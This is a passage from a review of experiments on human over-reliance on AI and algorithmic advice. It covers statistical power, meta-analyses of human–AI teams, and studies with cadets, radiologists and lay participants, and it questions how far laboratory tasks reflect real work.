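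Most of these experiments also gave participants only one task. At work, a doctor may have to answer a phone call while reading a scan, and a drone operator may have to watch several screens. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have linked automation bias mainly to multitasking, although it also occurs in single tasks. A countdown shortens the time for a task but doesn't make people divide their attention, remember where they were before an interruption or decide which task to neglect.

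Fatigue and high stakes are also hard to reproduce in a short session. Participants in the face-matching experiment took about 22 minutes on average, and those in the luggage experiment took about an hour. People get worse at matching faces the longer they work, so a tired officer at the end of a shift might rely on the algorithm more than these participants did. Higher stakes could have the opposite effect. Haduong and Smith's participants slowed down when a wrong answer cost them 80 cents, and a doctor who fears harming a patient may take extra time even when others are waiting.

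## What few participants and few trials can show

Several of the time-pressure experiments found no significant rise in over-reliance. Hurried people may accept no more wrong advice than unhurried people, or the experiments may have had too few participants or trials to detect a rise. Researchers can assess the second possibility by calculating statistical power, ideally before they recruit anyone.

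### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose that people follow 30% of wrong advice when they have plenty of time and 40% when they have a deadline. A researcher randomly assigns people to one condition or the other and shows each person one piece of wrong advice. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researcher needs roughly this many people:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

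Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.3 and 0.4. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The result is 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller differences take many more people to detect. A rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,370 people per group.

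The researcher can recruit fewer people by showing each of them more wrong advice. But ten answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person always responds in the same way. With m pieces of wrong advice per person:

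design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

people per group = 353 × design effect ÷ m

For ρ = 0.3, this gives:

| Pieces of wrong advice per person | Design effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 353 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 155 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 131 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 118 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 111 |

The first few extra trials per person greatly reduce the number of people needed, but later ones reduce it very little. If ρ is 0.3, each group needs at least 106 people (353 × 0.3), however many trials each person completes. The value of 0.3 is only an assumption. With ten pieces of wrong advice per person, the researcher would need 67 people per group if ρ were 0.1 and 194 if it were 0.5.

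The table counts only trials with wrong advice. If the algorithm errs on one case in ten, a participant needs about 100 trials to see ten errors.

Suppose the researcher can find only 27 people per group, the number of trainees in the blurred round of the Australian shooting experiment. With ten pieces of wrong advice each and ρ = 0.3, the researcher's experiment has 80% power only if over-reliance rises from 30% to about 52%. Its power to detect the 10-point rise is about 25%, so it would miss a real rise of that size about three times out of four.

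### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect. They are usually compatible with many other effects too, and a confidence interval shows which ones.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude from their non-significant results that software which labels objects on a screen has no significant influence on decisions in simple battlefield situations, though their standard errors show that much remains uncertain. They suggest that some of the ethical unease about such software is premature and some of the optimism unfounded, but they also call for more research.

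In the blurred cabin clips, the coefficient for correct labels is 0.14, with a standard error of 0.30. The researchers used effects coding, so this coefficient compares correct labels with the average of correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 0.73 (0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.30).

These numbers are changes in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct decision. Trainees were right in 49% of the blurred cabin clips, or log odds of −0.04. Adding each end of the interval to that gives −0.49 and 0.69, or accuracies of 38% and 67%. Correct labels could therefore have done anything from lowering accuracy by 11 points to raising it by 18, a difference that would matter to an army deciding whether to buy the software.

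The conversion is rough, because the same change in log odds shifts accuracy by fewer percentage points when accuracy is far from 50%, and trainees did much better with rifles than with cameras. The clear round had twice as many trainees, and the same calculation for its cabin clips gives a range of 51% to 70% around an accuracy of 61%.

The paper also converts its coefficients into probabilities, but it appears to misapply the coding. Three label conditions require two coded variables:

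| | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 0 |
| No label | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect label | −1 | −1 |

Switching from an incorrect label to a correct one changes both variables, but the published figures appear to have been calculated by changing only the first. For an armed figure in military clothing in the blurred clips, those figures show accuracy rising from 87.3% to 90.0%. Changing both variables gives 83.9% instead of 90.0%, so a correct label lowers estimated accuracy by about three points, rather than raising it by about three. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

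The direct comparison between correct and incorrect labels is even less certain. If the three conditions appeared equally often, the odds of a correct decision with correct labels could be anywhere from about a quarter to about twice the odds with incorrect labels.

The experiment does rule out very large effects. Across all clips in the clear round, accuracy was 2.7 points higher with correct labels than with incorrect ones. A simple calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a range of −5 to 11 points for this difference. The difference was 57 points for Holbrook and colleagues' students, so chance alone does not explain why the trainees relied on the advice so much less.

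To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance the largest effect that would be unimportant, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below it. Narrowing the interval for the blurred cabin clips to about 5 points either side would take more than 200 trainees, since halving a standard error requires four times as many people.

### Why small studies exaggerate

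Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the invented experiment with 27 people per group, the smallest significant difference is about 15 points. If the true difference is 10 points, a result can be significant only when chance inflates the difference by at least half. On average, the significant results would show a difference of about 20 points, twice the true one.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (2019), a tutorial for psychologists, warns that underpowered studies miss most true effects, and that when they detect one, it is because the effect in their sample happens to be much larger than the true effect. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this exaggeration a magnitude error, or Type M error, in 2014.

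The exaggeration can carry over into later studies. A researcher who believes the 20-point estimate would calculate that a replication needs 33 people per group, when detecting a 10-point effect takes 131. The replication would then have less than a one-in-three chance of succeeding, and its failure would look like evidence against a real effect.

When results narrowly miss significance, the tutorial notes, researchers are tempted to explain patterns that do not exist. In the blurred cabin clips, the coefficient for clips without labels is −0.55, with a standard error of 0.31, which suggests that trainees did worse without any label. But the paper reports eight label coefficients. If labels had no effect and the coefficients were independent, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one would come this close to significance. An explanation for the result, such as that a label of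 any kind draws attention to the object, may therefore be explaining chance variation.

An underpowered result is no more informative when participants are scarce. The tutorial therefore rejects scarcity as a defence of small samples, even though researchers who study soldiers or pathologists can reasonably say that they cannot recruit hundreds of them.

### Cases are a sample too

An experiment has a sample of cases as well as a sample of people. If 500 people judge the same six wrong recommendations, the researcher learns a lot about those six, but the result may not hold for a different six. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny argued in 2012 that social psychologists routinely treated only their participants as a sample.

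Suppose that a deadline makes people accept more wrong advice, but that the increase varies from case to case with a standard deviation of τ. Even with unlimited participants, the standard error of the average increase cannot fall below:

smallest possible standard error = τ ÷ √(number of cases)

If the average increase is 10 points, τ is 15 points and there are six cases, as with the wrong verdicts in the face-matching experiment, the standard error is at least 6.1 points. The experiment could therefore easily find anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 22. Reaching 80% power would take about 18 cases, and recruiting more participants can't make up for having fewer cases.

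The Australian clips illustrate the risk. Trainees were right in about 61% of the clear cabin clips and, by subtraction from the overall figure, about 94% of the clear walking clips. The harmless object was a camera in the cabin clips and a phone in the walking clips. The researchers chose an unusual-looking camera because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects. From the cabin clips alone, a reader would conclude that trainees often shoot people with harmless objects, but the walking clips suggest that they seldom do. Two objects are too few to show which result is more typical.

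### Comparing answers with a coin toss

In a two-answer task, a person who guesses is right half the time, so researchers often test whether participants did better than 50%. Pollet and Little (2017) simulated forced-choice experiments with 30 to 120 participants and 2 to 34 trials each. They found that 50% is a weak benchmark when there are few trials. Adding trials helped, but going from 2 to 8 helped much more than going from 28 to 34.

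Simple arithmetic shows why the gains shrink. The standard deviation of one guesser's score is 50 points divided by the square root of the number of trials:

| Trials per person | Standard deviation of one guesser's score | Usual range for the average of 30 guessers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 37% to 63% |
| 8 | 18 points | 44% to 56% |
| 28 | 9 points | 47% to 53% |
| 34 | 9 points | 47% to 53% |

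Thirty people who know nothing can easily average 60% correct over two trials each, but the same average over 28 or 34 trials each would be strong evidence that they know something.

The benchmark has a more basic fault in experiments with advice, because people can beat chance and still use the advice badly. Ben, the invented participant who changed many right answers to follow wrong advice, scored 68 out of 100 but would have done better alone.

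A switching rate of 50% has no special meaning, because the best rate depends on how reliable the advice is. Testing accuracy against 50% can also mislead if one answer is correct more often than the other. If nine in ten of the figures shown are unarmed, someone who always answers "unarmed" is right 90% of the time without looking at them.

### Few people and many trials

Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend experiments in which a few people each complete a very large number of trials. They were responding to a crisis of confidence in psychology. A large collaboration had repeated 100 published studies, and about two-thirds of the attempts failed to reproduce the original result. Many psychologists concluded that experiments needed more participants, and some journals began to reject work with small samples.

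Smith and Little argue that adding participants will not fix vague theories, poor measurements or badly controlled experiments. If a researcher measures each person precisely, every participant is a complete experiment, and each additional participant is a replication. An average over many people can also hide differences in how they behave. For instance, the mean weight on advice may be 0.3 even if no participant's own weight is close to 0.3.

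Their main evidence comes from vision research, where published experiments often have only two or three participants, some of them members of the laboratory. They see no sign that this field has an unusually bad replication problem. They also point to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested himself repeatedly and discovered how memories fade. They concede that enduring results like his are a biased selection, since nobody remembers the small studies that led nowhere, and that vision researchers benefit from a close link between behaviour and physiology.

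The argument works best when people differ little, as is often true in basic vision. People differ more in how readily they take advice, but researchers can remove much of this difference by testing everyone under every condition, so that each person serves as their own comparison.

In the deadline example, about 25 people would be enough if each saw ten pieces of wrong advice with the deadline and ten without. This assumes the deadline affects everyone equally. If its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the number rises to about 42, still far fewer than the 262 needed for two separate groups.

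### An experiment with 1,200 trials per person

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a design close to the one that Smith and Little defend. The researchers paid 36 students in Taiwan to take part for three hours. On each trial, a student saw one of four shapes and had two seconds to decide whether it looked more like a circle or an ellipse. Two of the shapes were easy to classify and two were difficult.

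Each student completed 400 trials with a simulated aid that was right 82% of the time, 400 with one that was right 50% and 400 with no aid. Each aid had its own cartoon face, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. The better aid gave each student about 72 pieces of wrong advice, whereas an algorithm that is right 80% of the time would give 6 in a 30-trial experiment.

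The large number of trials made small effects measurable. On difficult shapes, students were about 2 percentage points more accurate with the better aid than with the worse one (confidence interval from just above 0 to 3 points). They were significantly more accurate when the better aid's advice was right than when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant for the worse aid, which suggests they had learned to give its advice little weight.

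With so many trials, the researchers could also compare each student's whole range of response times with and without an aid. They then repeated the experiment with another 36 students and mixed the aids at random within each session. The better aid again led to higher accuracy on difficult shapes.

But the small sample makes every exclusion important. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the first 36 students because they were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged. But in a task with two possible answers, a student who is wrong when the aid is wrong has given the same answer as the aid, so these four may have been the students who relied on it most.

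If, hypothetically, the other 32 students had followed 15% of the wrong advice and these four had followed 70%, excluding the four would have lowered the average from 21% to 15%. Excluding inattentive participants is common and often sensible, but here the criterion for inattention was also a measure of over-reliance.

An experiment like this can show how a person's reliance changes with the algorithm's error rate, the difficulty of the case or the time available. It can also show how people learn from feedback, and whether an effect appears in nearly all or only a few participants.

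A study of 36 students from one university cannot show how common over-reliance is in a population, because the participants are too few and too alike. It is also not suited to comparing separate groups, such as experienced and new staff, because differences between people don't cancel out in such comparisons. It provides little evidence about how people treat an unfamiliar algorithm on the first day, because each person has only one first day.

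Many trials do not guarantee many different cases, either. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study saw the same four shapes hundreds of times. This repetition is a reasonable way to gain precision on a question about perception, but it does not reflect work such as radiology, where the scans vary.

### The size of a typical experiment

Recent experiments on reliance are usually much larger than the military ones. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, with a standard deviation of about 274. This wide spread suggests that a few very large experiments raise the average and that many had well under 309 participants. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, mostly recruited through online platforms, and about a third used simulated algorithms.

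Researchers usually divide participants among several conditions. An average sample of 309, split into four equal groups, would have about 77 people in each. If everyone completed 30 trials with an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, each person would see six pieces of wrong advice. With ρ = 0.3, this experiment would have 80% power to detect a rise in over-reliance from 30% to about 44%, but only about 53% power to detect a rise to 40%.

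Raees and Papangelis also found little agreement on what to measure. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. Definitions of these terms differ too, so it is hard to combine small experiments into one larger estimate of over-reliance, though easier to do so for accuracy.

### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis can overcome the low power of individual studies by combining their results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

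They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
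| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better at the task with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, however, the combination beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the algorithm is wrong.

Cabrera and colleagues gave participants an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Participants classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

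The second comparison also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because it uses the higher of the two measured scores as the standard. If people and the AI are about equally good, the one with the higher score has probably been a little lucky.

The experiments' results differed widely. The I² statistic estimates the share of variation between results that is not due to chance in sampling participants. It was 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the two and 93.8% for the comparison with people alone. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues could explain some of the variation, but much remained unexplained.

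Part of the variation may come from the number of cases. Some experiments estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from 15. For a system that is right 75% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 2 percentage points with 500 images and 11 with 15. Vaccaro and colleagues gave more weight to experiments whose results varied less across participants, as meta-analysts usually do, but they acknowledge that their weights ignore the number of cases. An experiment with hundreds of people and 15 images could therefore count for more than it should.

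Publication bias affects one of the main results more than the other. If researchers and journals favour positive findings, small studies will tend to be published only when their effects are large. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in the comparison with people alone, so the estimated benefit of 0.64, which they did not correct for this bias, may be too high. They found no such pattern in the comparison with the better of the person or the algorithm alone. They also argue that a bias towards positive findings would have raised that average, which was negative.

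### What pooling cannot repair

Each experiment's result has three parts:

result = effect at work + distortion from the experiment's design + chance error

Chance errors differ from one experiment to the next, so they largely cancel out in an average. The average of 106 experiments of equal size has about a tenth of the chance error of a single experiment. But averaging does not reduce a distortion that all the experiments share. The pooled estimate is then precise but wrong, and its narrow confidence interval makes it look trustworthy.

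Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. The median number of trials was 30. The typical study had a single session and no practice trials, and it never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 had any condition with such feedback.

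People working with AI did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone in the studies with feedback (g = 0.12), and slightly worse in the studies without it (g = −0.17). Neither result was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that the two results differed was weak.

Feedback made a larger difference when participants also saw explanations of the AI's advice. The average was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation to judge the AI only if they later learn whether the AI was right. This would help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, since most participants who saw them received no feedback.

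The positive figure rests on only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in ways that matter more than feedback. Berger and colleagues accounted for other features one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But they say that only varying feedback within a single experiment can establish the cause, and none of the 74 studies did that. Because they reanalysed the same papers, their results also don't cover AI systems released after mid-2023.

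Berger and colleagues could examine the effect of feedback only because a few researchers had provided it. A meta-analyst cannot test the effect of a design choice that nearly every study shares. About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which ranges from a substantial loss to a large gain. Another hundred forced-choice experiments would narrow the estimate for forced choices, but they would not show what participants would do if they could order another test or ask a colleague.

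## Professional participants and realistic simulations

Most participants in experiments on reliance are laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. Researchers can bring an experiment closer to real work by recruiting people who do the job, or by making the task more like the job. They can measure the effect of the participants by giving soldiers and students the same task, and the effect of the task by giving similar people two versions of it. If they change both at once, they can't tell which change caused a difference in the results.

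### The same task for cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which appeared in a journal the following year. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice trials with feedback, then ten trials in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the aircraft fully. After their first answer in each of these ten trials, they usually received advice from a simulated AI or a simulated human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

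Participants switched answers on 23% of the trials with advice. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of switching after AI advice. The probability was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as showing that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. But they counted switches to both right and wrong answers, so the pattern shows how much people relied on the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much.

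They defended using the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military operators to do this task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey (2022) who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

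| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Background in AI (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Wrong AI advice followed, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.0% to 21.3% | 4.4% to 12.1% |

The last two rows cover only the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The researchers adjusted the percentages for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, so the assumption that the two groups behave alike looks wrong.

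It is less clear that military training caused the difference. In a two-answer task, 52% accuracy is barely better than guessing, and someone with that accuracy should defer to almost any algorithm that beats chance. Many members of the public apparently never learned to tell the aircraft apart, even though the practice trials had no time limit, so they had little reason to defend their first answer.

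Adjusting for practice scores doesn't fully solve this problem, because five trials give only a rough measure of skill. A person with a true accuracy of 77% would get three or fewer of the five right about a third of the time. The adjustment also left out other differences between the groups. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and chatbots became widely used between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap should not affect a task based on the shapes of aircraft, but they also attribute part of the cadets' stronger background in AI to that gap.

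West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may have helped, though they say they can't prove it. Their own model gives this explanation little support, because a person's background in AI had no measurable effect on how much wrong advice they followed, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

Cadets paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They switched on 8.5% of trials when the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and on 4.6% when it said that the adviser was still in training. The public switched on 11.7% and 11.4% of trials, respectively. These rates come from the paper's text, but its tables give overall switching rates about twice as high. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.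 But both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the experiment can't show whether cadets' trust would track an adviser's real reliability.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did, on 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. These figures probably include many trials where the participant didn't reject the advice. Kahn and colleagues say they included only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials they report for cadets match the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44%). The advice was right in about half of those trials, so the 229 classed as rejections make up nearly nine-tenths of the trials with right advice. In most of them, the cadet had presumably given the right answer already and had nothing to switch to. Because cadets were better at the task, this would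 inflate their figure more than the public's and could hide a real difference between the groups.

### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 practising radiologists on a task close to their normal work. The radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

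| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong one more than half the time.

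The value of that protection depends on how often the system is wrong. In this experiment, 30% of suggestions were wrong, and the percentages imply an overall accuracy of about 71% for the most experienced radiologists and 62% for the least. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the figures would be about 80% and 77%. A study that reported only overall accuracy with a good system could easily miss how differently the groups respond to the system's mistakes.

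The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 27 people in three groups are too few for precise estimates. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses for further testing. The review also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy, which is another reason to doubt that lessons about AI explain the West Point result.

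### Why cadets and volunteers are not working professionals

The cadets were about 23 years old on average and were taking an introductory course in international relations. They had military training but had not yet served as officers. Horowitz and Kahn note that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, so the cadets were not training specifically for this job. An air-defence operator who had used one system for years would know which aircraft it tends to confuse and which colleague to ask. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with non-commissioned officers and people later in their careers.

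People who volunteer for a study may also differ from those who don't. Of the 529 cadets the course director contacted, 236 completed the survey, in return for 0.1% of the course points. They may have been more interested in AI or more conscientious than the rest. Experiments with real professionals have the same problem, because doctors who give up an afternoon for research may not be typical of their hospital.

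Expertise is also narrow, so recruiting professionals adds less realism when the task prevents them from using what they know. A radiologist reading a mammogram can draw on thousands of earlier cases, but a soldier who has just learned to recognise an invented set of wing shapes is a beginner. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study estimated tumour cells, which is part of their job, whereas the officers in the Belgian experiment read short written scenarios about drone strikes.

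### Guessing what an algorithm will say

Researchers can also make a task unrealistic by asking participants for the wrong thing. Those who study explanations often show people a case and an explanation and ask them to predict the algorithm's answer. If people predict it well, the researchers conclude that the explanation helps people understand the algorithm and will help them make decisions.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this assumption with photographs of meals. In one online experiment, 183 people who were told each meal's true fat content predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The AI's answer and an explanation were given to 65 of them, and the rest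 received either the answer alone or no help.

The AI was right 75% of the time and gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates with known fat content, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trust with examples (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
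| Trust with ingredients (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Right when the AI erred, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Right when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answer preferred and trusted the examples, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations, but in the decision task, people caught significantly more of the AI's errors when they saw examples, even though they trusted the ingredient lists more. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have missed this advantage, and one who asked the people making decisions which version they liked would have chosen the ingredient lists, which led to more over-reliance.

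Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to study an algorithm to predict its answer, but they can skim or ignore its explanation when making a decision. A small follow-up supports this idea. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the examples, as in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more closely. The same could happen in experiments like *More Isn't Always Better*, where participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted before giving a final answer.

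The researchers repeated both main experiments and got the same main results, but each person in the decision task saw only three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, and all the evidence comes from one topic. The decision task was also far from real work, because laypeople looked at photographs of food that nobody was going to eat. It was more realistic in one important respect, because participants could choose how much attention to give the AI.

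### A middle ground between simple choices and field studies

Gurney, Miller and Pynadath argued in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023) that researchers had been relying on two extremes. Simple choice experiments isolate a cause, but they leave out the complicated decisions in which AI is most useful. Field studies include those decisions, but many other factors make the cause hard to identify. Gurney and colleagues proposed experiments that make the decision complex while keeping the setting artificial.

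They called a choice complex when its parts interact. Someone buying a home, for example, may care much less about the distance to the office if they can work remotely, and working remotely also affects how large a home they need. A person can't find the best option by considering each feature separately.

The researchers built a task with this structure and recruited 400 people online. Participants turned two dials with 24 settings each to find the combination with the highest score. The 576 combinations formed an invisible landscape in which nearby settings had similar scores. Some landscapes had one peak. Others had four, and in those a participant could mistake a lower peak for the highest one. Participants could learn a combination's score only by trying it, and they decided when to stop.

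Each person did two searches alone and then two with an AI, which took over one of the dials. The AI was a real but simple search program. It had no access to the landscape either, and it was more likely to try distant settings and accept worse scores early in the search. Participants knew that it would help but not how it worked.

Gurney and colleagues told half of the participants the best possible score. Separately, they presented the scores as gains to half and as losses to the other half. Both changes affected how people worked with the AI. Some participants, especially those shown losses, appeared to trust the AI too much and got worse results.

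This design removes several limits of the forced choice. Participants can gather more evidence, change direction and decide that they have searched enough, and the researchers can record every step. They also know the right answer, because they created the landscape. However, everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice could account for any difference between the two stages. (It can't account for the effects of gains, losses and the stated best score, which the researchers assigned at random.)

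The abstract dials also keep professional knowledge out of the experiment. This makes participants easier to compare, but a doctor who is good at spotting implausible recommendations would have no advantage. The task can show how people search with an AI but reveals little about how experts catch its mistakes.

### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses to select targets, and tested its effect on combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, contrary to common fears of automation bias. Explanations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract (reproduced in Schneier on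 Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026), led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

Holbrook and colleagues found almost the opposite with students and online adults, who often gave up their own answer when a robot disagreed. But the Israeli personnel were judging proposed strikes, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants were trying to remember a symbol. The participants and the information on the screen also differed, so the contrast doesn't show that realism turns over-reliance into aversion.

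When an algorithm recommends a strike, someone who turns it down because it would kill civilians may be objecting to the strike and not to the algorithm. To show algorithm aversion, an experiment has to compare responses to the same recommendation from an algorithm and from a person. Even if participants reject the algorithm's recommendation more often, they are mistaken only if the recommendation was good, and people may reasonably disagree about that when civilians are at risk.

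Explanations may make people more inclined to agree with recommendations, as the fuller display did for the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment. Aversion would then fall whether or not the recommendations were right. To show that explanations improve targeting decisions, researchers would need to find that people accept more good recommendations without accepting more bad ones.

### Three months with a robot or human adviser

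In most experiments, participants meet the adviser a few minutes before it gives its first recommendation. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 cadets in a military strategy course at the US Air Force Academy worked with an adviser for three months in a detailed simulation of a command centre. The adviser helped them gather intelligence and check targets. It was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

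At the end, the cadets read a short description of a war and chose how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After their first choice, they received written advice from their adviser to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. They chose again, received the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and chose a third time.

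After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person). After the second, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. Having five options showed partial shifts that a choice between two would have hidden.

The researchers conclude that robots can influence moral decisions as effectively as people. The two shares, 49% and 48%, are almost identical, but the experiment had too few cadets to rule out a sizeable difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 percentage points in favour of the human adviser to 27 in favour of the robot. The experiment also had no group that chose again without advice, so it can't show how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway.

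The three months of prior contact with the adviser are the most unusual part of the study, but their effect is unknown, as the researchers acknowledge. To measure it, they would have needed some cadets who met the adviser only on the day of the dilemma. One cadet with a human adviser wrote that they could not remember who the adviser was, so familiarity may have mattered less than the researchers hoped.

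The final decision was also much less realistic than the training. After months of working with maps, screens and intelligence reports, cadets answered a written question about a hypothetical war. Like the moral dilemmas in the Belgian experiment, the question had no agreed right answer, so the study could not measure over-reliance. Several cadets explained their choice by saying that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. Someone who rejects the advice for that reason may understand it but disagree with it.

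### The costs of realism

Realistic software is much easier to scale up than expert time or long collaboration. Once researchers have copied the software, thousands of people can use the copy, as the 2,015 participants in *Black Box Warfare* did. Participants were scarce in the mammography experiment, which had 27, and the adviser programme, which had 62, so both inevitably had less statistical power.

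Long studies also give researchers less control. Over three months, cadets talk to each other, instructors help some groups more than others, and advisers make different impressions. One cadet explained rejecting the human adviser's recommendation by calling him an idiot. Comparing a robot with a human adviser therefore partly measures reactions to that particular person. Researchers could not script every conversation for a whole term, as they can in a ten-minute experiment, without making the collaboration unlike real teamwork.

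A vivid setting may still lack real consequences. No patient in the mammography experiment depended on the radiologists' ratings, and no soldier or civilian died because of a cadet's choice. This could make participants careless, since they don't suffer for their mistakes, or unusually careful, since they know researchers are checking their answers. The direction of the error is hard to predict, so researchers can't simply correct for it.

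A task's realistic appearance can also distract from unrealistic features, such as how often the advice is wrong. The radiologists saw real mammograms, but 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The West Point task imitated a military identification job, but half of the advice was wrong, regardless of how much testing the adviser had supposedly undergone. An organisation would probably stop using a tool that failed so often. Professionals who use a better tool every day may see so few errors that they stop looking for them, and a short simulation with frequent errors can't reproduce that habit.

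## Trials and records from systems in use

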